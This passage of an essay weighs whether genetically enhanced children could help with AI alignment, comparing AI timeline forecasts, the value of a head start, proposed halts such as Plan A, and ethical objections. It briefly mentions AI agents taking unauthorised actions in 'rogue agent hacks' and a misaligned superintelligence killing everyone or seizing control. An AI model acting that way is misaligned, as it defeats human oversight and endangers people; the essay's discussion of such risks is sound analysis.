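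Limiting dangerous research doesn't automatically free resources for safety either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but expanded work on other models offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the replacement work concerned safety, but they suggest that researchers will quickly find other uses for freed computing power unless their company reserves it for safety.

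A company can also reverse its decision just as quickly. If a rival releases a better model, managers could move thousands of agents from alignment to capabilities the same afternoon, and the agents would probably comply. An enhanced researcher who had chosen alignment could refuse, or leave and continue the work elsewhere.

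## Will AI make enhancement redundant before enhanced children grow up?

An enhanced researcher who stays loyal to alignment is useful only if that person grows up before AI has settled the matter. AI development could go four ways:

1. AI-assisted alignment research succeeds. People learn how to make superintelligence safe, and then build it. Enhancement is redundant for this purpose, although parents may still want it for others.
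2. It fails irreversibly. A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone or takes control for good, and enhancement comes too late.
3. AI progress stalls well short of superintelligence, perhaps because the next step needs ideas that nobody has.
4. Governments or companies pause AI development, and the pause holds.

Whether enhanced children can help with alignment depends more on AI timelines than on optimism about the outcome. Someone who expects AI-assisted alignment to succeed by 2030 and someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 should therefore agree that enhanced children won't help. The first strongly enhanced children would reach 25 between 2057 and 2062 at best, so even a stall or pause in AI development would have to last a long time for them to contribute. A 20-year pause starting in 2027 would end when the oldest of them were 15.

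### When forecasters expect AI to do the research

The shortest well-documented forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

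For example, in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months. He estimated that the speed-up would be about 20 by the time a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. For the gain to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every eight months instead, the date would be mid-2029.

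These forecasts change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance that automated programming would arrive by January 2030. By November, he and his colleagues thought that full automation of research, a harder milestone, would probably come in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

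A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it may also mean the measurement is wrong. METR's estimate has a wide range and covers only one company. The forecasters' other methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Larger panels expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Participants estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed,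 so a cautious panel could put the date some years after the technology arrived. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI.

| Who or what | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's whole research staff | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
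| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| Experts, April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |
| Children from today's embryo selection | First reach 25 | 2052 |
| Children from a strong method | First reach 25 | 2057 to 2062 |

Even the slow forecasts put AGI before the first strongly enhanced researchers, though a median of 2050 still means about a 50% chance that AGI arrives later than that.

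The slow forecasts have also been inaccurate recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class, a list of seven famous problems. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, a few months after the panel gave its date of 2050 for AGI, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of these problems.

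Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so their error there may not extend to all intellectual work. Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic: things they expected in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 15 months from December 2026. Even if it took three times as long, it would arrive in September 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable, which is a reason to plan for a wide range of dates.

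### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen has argued for that wide range since before the recent acceleration. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. He thinks AGI probably needs several more ideas as significant as gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Companies have multiplied their chips but not the number of great thinkers working on what intelligence is. Some of those ideas also have to come one after another, so adding people can't speed them up much.

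He also describes a "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people conclude that the model must be surprisingly intelligent, but they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen debated this with Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that AI companies' current work would produce it by then at less than 4%. He accepted that AI could speed up their work, but thought they were mostly not working on the ideas AGI still needs. He argued that most researchers never have such an idea, and that giving researchers ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many.

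Demski replied that the companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones approached a limit, first to training models on human preferences and then to training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. An observer at the debate had compared finding AI's weaknesses to whack-a-mole, because new ones keep appearing. Demski answered that capabilities researchers, unlike alignment researchers, can retry without limit. He also thought AI could set off rapid progress without being very creative, by doing the hard work of AI research and leaving people free to think.

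When a commenter asked Benson-Tilsen what would change his mind, he named three things an AI could do: invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by itself, or match current models after training on 300 times less data.

The results of 2026 count against Demski, though not decisively. In 2025, he said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error. AI has since solved hundreds of significant open problems, so "poor performance on truly novel" tasks no longer describes it well. But people had posed those problems, and a proof can be new without introducing a concept that others want to use. The models also learned from enormous amounts of text, so the results don't show whether AI can pass the test of learning from less data.

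How far a sceptic should move depends on how surprising the results were. The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose someone began 2026 with a 4% belief that current methods are nearly enough for AGI, and thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year if so, but only a 5% chance if big ideas were missing. A solution should then raise the 4% to 29% (0.02/0.068). But Benson-Tilsen had written earlier that AI would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, which people can solve by working through existing concepts. If he would have given the solution a 25% chance even with big ideas missing, it should raise the 4% only to 8% (0.02/0.26).

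Evidence about AI research is more relevant than evidence about mathematics, and it is mixed. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training technique, models recovered at most 35% of a human improvement, whereas OpenAI's researchers credited an agent with helping to find key insights for a new model. A probability under 4% for 2030 now looks too low. But Benson-Tilsen's more general point, that nobody has shown how many ideas are missing, is still a good reason to keep substantial probability on later decades. *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly assumes a substantial chance of AGI within 10 years and a substantial chance of none for many decades.

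### What would a ten-year head start be worth?

Funders could make a strong enhancement method ready sooner. This helps only if enhanced people would finish their work before AI's decisive period with the head start but not without it. In that period, AI either becomes safe for good or causes an irreversible disaster. The head start makes no difference if the period comes so early that the work would be too late anyway, or so late that the work would be done in time without it.

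Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, put this into a formula. Let F(t) be the probability that AI has caused ruin by year t, and g(t) the probability density for a plan taking t years from its start. Then starting in year s₁ instead of year s₂ lowers the risk by

∫ g(t) [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

The term in square brackets is the chance that ruin occurs between the two finishing dates. The integral averages this chance over how long the plan might take.

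In his main example, AI has a 5% chance of causing ruin each year. Enhanced people start alignment research 20 years after an enhancement method becomes available, and the research has ten stages that take two years each on average. Making the method available in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk of ruin by 3.2 percentage points. The world has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years without ruin (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of lasting 20, a difference of 24 points. It then has about a 13.5% chance of getting through the 20-year wait and the research without ruin, and 13.5% of 24 is 3.2.

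The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 1% a year, the same head start would be worth 5.8 points. At 20% a year, it would be worth about 0.003 points, because the world would almost certainly end before either group finished. tsvibt also assumes that nothing else prevents ruin and that enhanced people eventually succeed, so the true values are lower.

A constant yearly risk probably doesn't fit most people's beliefs. Demski, for example, expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after 2030, because spending on computing power can't keep growing as it has. The table gives three invented sets of beliefs about the decisive period. It assumes that extra funding would make a strong method ready in 2031 instead of 2041. The first children would then reach 25 in 2057 instead of 2067, and complete ten years of research in 2067 instead of 2077.

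| Decisive period | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 85% | 45% | 10% |
| 2037–2046 | 6% | 20% | 15% |
| 2047–2066 | 4% | 17% | 30% |
| 2067–2076 | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 2077 or later, or never | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The head start matters only if the decisive period falls in 2067–2076. If there is a 30% chance that the enhanced group would then prevent a disaster that nobody else could, the head start reduces the risk of disaster by 0.3 percentage points on short timelines, 1.8 on medium ones and 4.5 on long ones. Even 0.3 points would be a lot if the disaster were human extinction, but the same money might do more elsewhere.

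Having enhanced researchers at all lowers the risk more than having them ten years sooner. On the same assumptions, a group that finished in 2067 would lower the risk by 1.5, 5.4 and 13.5 points, compared with having no group.

*Views on when AGI comes* claims that if enhanced people could solve alignment and ordinary people couldn't, producing enhanced people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. This is right in that either change gives enhanced people an extra year before AGI. But a delay also gives an extra year to ordinary researchers, who are already working on alignment with AI tools.

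Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends choosing which timelines to prepare for by considering both how likely each is and how much difference the work would make in it. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because they are riskier and easier to plan for. That may be good advice for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't strengthen the case for enhancement before birth, which makes almost no direct difference on short timelines, however risky they are.

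### AI can speed up biology, but not childhood

AI might shorten the wait by solving the biological problems that hold up strong enhancement. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to have a large effect on medicine. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's median forecasts for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050: 500,000 if AI progresses rapidly and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly.

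But AI could save at most the development time. If it made a strong method ready in 2027 instead of 2031 to 2036, the first children would be born in 2028 and reach 25 in 2053. Doctors would still have to watch the first children grow up before they could be sure the method was safe.

AI good enough to do this would probably also be close to automating AI research, so the same progress would bring the decisive period forward. Saving four to nine years helps only if AI development then stops or stalls. This combination would help most during a pause in which biologists keep using existing models.

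If a safe and effective way to enhance adults is possible at all, AI could bring it forward more than any other form of enhancement, because it does not require waiting for children to grow up.

### Would visible progress make people less eager for AI?

Enhancement might affect AI development before any enhanced person starts work. If people saw it as another way to get new medicines and scientific discoveries, they might be more willing to do without superintelligence. A pause in AI development would then be easier to defend, because its supporters could point to the advances that enhanced researchers might make.

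The effect would probably be slow, because children born in 2032 wouldn't be old enough for informative cognitive tests until about 2040. Until then, supporters could show only healthy babies and high genetic scores, which would hardly persuade an investor who expected superintelligence in 2029.

Enhancement could also have the opposite effect and make AI developers hurry. This danger also seems small on short timelines, because a company that expects to succeed within three years has little reason to worry about enhanced children who are still infants. Both effects could be much larger during a long pause. A group of brilliant ten-year-olds might persuade one government to keep waiting, but convince its rival to restart AI development before they grew up. There is no good evidence about which reaction would be stronger. Sharing the enhancement technology between countries would probably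 reduce the pressure to restart.

### Align AI first, enhance people later?

Some critics of enhancement accept its goals but would develop aligned superintelligence first. An aligned superintelligence could probably find safer and more effective methods than people could, perhaps including some for adults. Parents wouldn't have to risk unforeseen side effects in their children, and society could take longer to decide who should have access.

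The possibility that AI will make enhancement redundant is a strong argument against rushing. If AI-assisted alignment succeeded in 2035, a child born in 2034 after enhancement with a poorly tested method would have been put at risk without any benefit to alignment. The child would also live for decades with any mistake that a later method could have avoided.

However, using this argument against enhancement for alignment assumes that people can solve alignment without enhanced researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement because they doubt this. If they waited for aligned AI before pursuing enhancement, they would be postponing what they think is probably needed to build it. The argument is more persuasive to people who think AI-assisted alignment is likely to succeed, and it is stronger against enhancement methods that pose large risks to children.

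People might learn to trust AI with biology before they can trust it to design its successors, because they can test its predictions in cells and animals. During a pause, that kind of AI could make enhancement safer even if no one had yet solved the alignment of superintelligence.

### Short, medium and long timelines

If the decisive period comes before 2037, enhancement will be either redundant or too late. The oldest strongly enhanced child would be about four by then, and children from embryos selected today would be no older than nine. For funders with such short timelines, paying for enhancement before birth in the hope of getting alignment researchers makes sense only if they also expect a very long pause.

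Enhanced children would still contribute little directly between 2037 and 2056. People selected as embryos today could start contributing towards the end of that period, but their average gain would be a few IQ points at best. A strongly enhanced prodigy might do useful work from 2047, at age 15. Adult enhancement could matter much more than either, if someone developed it in time.

Strong enhancement could matter a great deal from about 2057. If AI had stalled because important ideas were missing, people who were better at having difficult ideas would be unusually valuable, and they would have AI tools at least as good as today's. But unless a pause was also in force, some of them might find the missing ideas and end the stall before anyone had solved alignment.

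## Is enhancement good insurance if AI-assisted alignment fails?

Strongly enhanced researchers could do little for alignment before about 2057. Funders might still pay for enhancement as insurance, in case AI-assisted alignment fails and governments stop AI development before the failure becomes a disaster. But this insurance would work only if someone contained the danger during the decades before these researchers could help.

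### What has to go right

For the insurance to prevent a disaster, four things have to happen:

1. People notice that AI-assisted alignment is failing while they can still act.
2. Governments halt AI development for the decades it takes enhanced children to grow up and do the research.
3. Scientists develop a strong enhancement method that works.
4. Enhanced researchers solve alignment where ordinary researchers, given the same extra decades, would have failed.

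Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances are 50%, 10%, 50% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Enhancement would then prevent a disaster in 0.5% of the cases where AI-assisted alignment failed (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005).

| Condition | Assumed chance | Result if that chance were 10 points higher | Result if it were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice in time | 50% | 0.6% | 1% |
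| The halt lasts for decades | 10% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Enhancement works | 50% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Enhanced researchers do better | 20% | 0.75% | 2.5% |

Doubling any of the four chances doubles the overall chance that the insurance works. But the chance of a halt has the most room to rise. It is only 10%, so the insurance would work only 10% of the time even if the other three conditions were certain.

A 10% chance of a halt that long isn't especially pessimistic. If governments had a 50% chance of agreeing to one, and the agreement then had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a 30-year halt would be about 11% (0.5 × 0.95³⁰).

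Donors also can't take credit for the whole 0.5%, because fertility companies and university scientists would do some of the work anyway. If a donor's money raised the chance that enhancement works from 40% to 50%, the money would add only 0.1 percentage points.

### Would people notice in time?

AI companies react to failures they can see. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But the incidents involved unauthorised actions that investigators could trace. A safety method that works on current models and fails on far more capable ones might give no such warning. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wrote *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), thinks there is about a 50% chance that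 smarter-than-human AI kills everyone.

Governments could also halt development without waiting for a failure. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Such a ban would remove the first condition, which would double the result to 1% if the ban were as likely to last as a halt that followed a failure.

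### From six weeks to several decades

The pauses that AI companies have offered are far too short for enhancement to help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Such a change of belief is close to the failure of AI-assisted alignment that enhancement would insure against, but a halt by Anthropic alone wouldn't stop its competitors.

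Amodei wants to slow down. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve future ones.

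In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He also estimates that the waiting period would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 25-year delay would be at least 60 times as long as that. Lifland welcomes these measures but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

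| Proposal | What it restricts | Length or expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | One company's next large training run | Six weeks, delaying dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using much stronger models to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, delaying white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months |
| Plan A | The speed of AI progress worldwide | Superintelligence arrives 10 years later |
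| Plan S | All progress in frontier AI capabilities | At least a few years, with no fixed end |
| MIRI's draft international agreement | The development of superintelligence | Potentially decades |

Plan A is the main recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

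The two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the best human geniuses, keep it under heavy guard and use it to solve alignment. Plan A would therefore give AI-assisted alignment more time. The first strongly enhanced children, born between 2032 and 2037, would be three to eight years old when Plan A ended.

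Plan S and MIRI's draft agreement could last long enough for enhancement to help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a worldwide moratorium that might have to last through decades of research before development could safely resume. But a halt with no fixed end could still be short.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. The US-Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START held for a few decades but have expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of AI chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would remain.

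In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed making the halt harder to reverse by destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines needed to build new factories. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need another 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. A halt that lasted only 15 years could therefore delay advanced AI by 25 to 35 years, which would give enhancement more time to work.

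One of the scenario's authors thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much larger advantage once everyone else had so few. The proposal would also require governments to accept a huge stock market crash.

### Why Plan S left out enhancement

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why Plan S didn't include enhancement, since a long halt is the obvious time for it. A co-author replied that the team had worked out Plan A in more detail than the alternatives, and that enhancement seemed less important than its supporters thought. The co-author argued that reliable lie detectors, better public reasoning or a rule that developers must prove their AI safe could also leave the world better prepared, and that enhanced children might grow up to race towards superintelligence faster. The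 co-author also admitted being reluctant to discuss a topic that would "raise a lot of hackles".

The reader thought most of these alternatives were much weaker. Using the reversal test, the reader argued that a world three standard deviations higher in IQ would probably have options that nobody can see now. The reader thought alignment was extremely difficult, perhaps further beyond today's knowledge than a Moon landing was beyond that of the ancient Greeks. Plan A had doubted that people would do much differently with a longer halt, but the reader thought they would pursue enhancement.

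The author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years even at an extremely fast pace, and probably more than 60. They also pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs, which hasn't stopped them from racing.

They were partly discussing different things. Using enhancement as insurance would take perhaps a few thousand exceptional researchers, so the difficulty of enhancing everyone doesn't count against it. But the reader's comparison was with a world in which everyone is much wiser about AI, which doesn't show what a few thousand researchers would achieve in an otherwise unchanged world. The comparison supports a much larger programme than the one funders could start now.

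The AI Futures Project hasn't entirely ruled out enhancement. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) writes that versions of Plan S could use different conditions for restarting AI development, including progress in alignment, lie detectors, human uploads or intelligence enhancement.

### How much money is involved?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for humanity's long-term survival, included a round on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" in its 2026 grantmaking. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million in this round, out of $20 million to $40 million or more for the year. Benson-Tilsen, one of several people who recommend the grants, has little interest in projects whose best plausible outcome is a small gain.

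These sums could pay for several laboratory projects, but not a full programme. At $4 million a year, funders would need 25 years to provide $100 million, the top of Branwen's range for iterated embryo selection. Kman gives no figure for the huge project on adult gene editing.

Suppose a serious programme, including animal studies and long safety trials, cost $1 billion. If AI-assisted alignment had a 50% chance of failing, and the programme raised the chance of avoiding disaster in those cases by 0.1 percentage points, it would lower the overall risk of disaster by 0.05 points. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 4 million lives, at $250 each. Few charities could match that, which helps explain why such small probabilities attract donors. But every number here is a guess, and if the chance of a long enough halt were 1% instead of 10%, each life saved would cost $2,500.

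### Other insurance

Money spent on making a halt enforceable may do more than money spent on enhancement. Astral Codex Ten describes technology for monitoring what data centres are doing, which could be ready in one or two years. A halt could also help without enhancement, for example by giving ordinary researchers more time. Suppose a lasting halt gave people a 30% chance of avoiding disaster by any means, including enhancement. If $1 billion spent on verification raised the chance of such a halt from 10% to 12%, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.3 percentage points. That is three times the gain from the enhancement programme, and the monitoring technology would be useful in a short halt too.

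There is still a case for doing some enhancement research early. If strong enhancement took ten years to develop and scientists started only after a halt began, the halt might have to last 40 years instead of 30. If the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the extra decade would cut its chance of lasting long enough from 21% to 13%.

More human alignment researchers would help sooner. At $300,000 a year each (another invented figure), $1 billion would pay for about 330 researchers for ten years. Companies can also move existing staff, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The added researchers would be useful whether or not governments agreed to a halt.

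However, good insurance has to work when the main plan fails. If AI-assisted alignment fails because nobody can judge the results or think of the necessary idea, another 330 researchers of similar ability might fail for the same reason. Enhancement is more likely to help then, if there is enough time. If the failure comes from haste or commercial pressure, ordinary researchers with an enforceable halt would be much better insurance.

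### Ethical and political objections

Many people will regard any programme to produce more intelligent children as eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's genes. In the twentieth century, governments in several countries sterilised people they considered unfit, and Nazi Germany murdered disabled people. Supporters reply that they want to give parents a choice, without the state deciding who may have children. That difference is important, but a government that believed its survival depended on enhanced researchers would have a strong motive to pressure parents. Using enhancement as insurance for humanity is also closer to the old eugenics than helping parents avoid disease is, because it values children partly for their usefulness to others.

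Future children can't consent to enhancement, but that alone doesn't rule it out, because they can't consent to being born or to their upbringing either. Parents normally justify the risks they take for a child by the benefit to that child. Choosing between embryos also raises the non-identity problem. If the parents had chosen another embryo, a different child would have existed, so the chosen one can't easily claim that the choice made them worse off. Editing is different because the same embryo could have developed without the edits, so a person harmed by them would have a much clearer complaint.

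Unequal access is already a problem. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Public funding could make access fairer, but it wouldn't end the competition. If every applicant to a university gained five IQ points, the university would still have the same number of places. Scientific discoveries, by contrast, can benefit everyone, though that may not reassure a family that feels it has to keep up.

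The objection to raising children for a task is harder to answer. A child who knows that their parents and a group of donors expect them to save the world doesn't have much freedom to become a musician. The decent solution is to offer enhancement to parents who want it for their own reasons, and let the children choose their careers. But most of them would then choose other work, which makes enhancement less likely to work as insurance. The programme would need to be much larger to produce the same number of alignment researchers.

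Enhancement could also reduce support for AI safety. Some members of the effective altruism movement already object that discussions of eugenics make their community less welcoming, and politicians who favour a halt might not want to be associated with "superbabies". On the figures used above, reducing the chance of a lasting halt from 10% to 9% would mean a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.15 percentage points, which is more than the 0.1 points gained from the enhancement programme. Supporters could reduce this risk by keeping the two campaigns and their funding separate, as long as they were open about any connection. They shouldn't make a halt depend on enhancement, since many people would accept a halt but not enhancement.

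### Would enhancement be worth funding anyway?

Enhancement could have benefits that don't depend on AI. Embryo selection can lower the risk of some diseases, and eggs grown from skin cells could help infertile couples. More able people might make discoveries in medicine and other sciences. Companies can sell treatments for disease and infertility, so donors would add most by funding work that companies neglect, such as basic research on the chemical marks in eggs and long-term studies of children's health.

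These benefits could justify much laboratory research even if it were never needed for alignment, but they don't justify haste. An infertile couple may reasonably accept some risk to have a child, but a couple who could conceive normally would want much better evidence before using an untested method to raise their child's IQ by 50 points. Researchers could spend another ten years on animal studies without losing most of the medical benefits.

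The insurance argument favors less caution, because every year of caution lengthens the halt to AI development that enhancement needs. But an extra 0.1 percentage points, calculated from invented figures, is a poor reason to expose a child to serious and possibly lifelong harm. Parents and doctors should therefore use a strong enhancement method only when it would be a good choice for the child even if the child never works on alignment.
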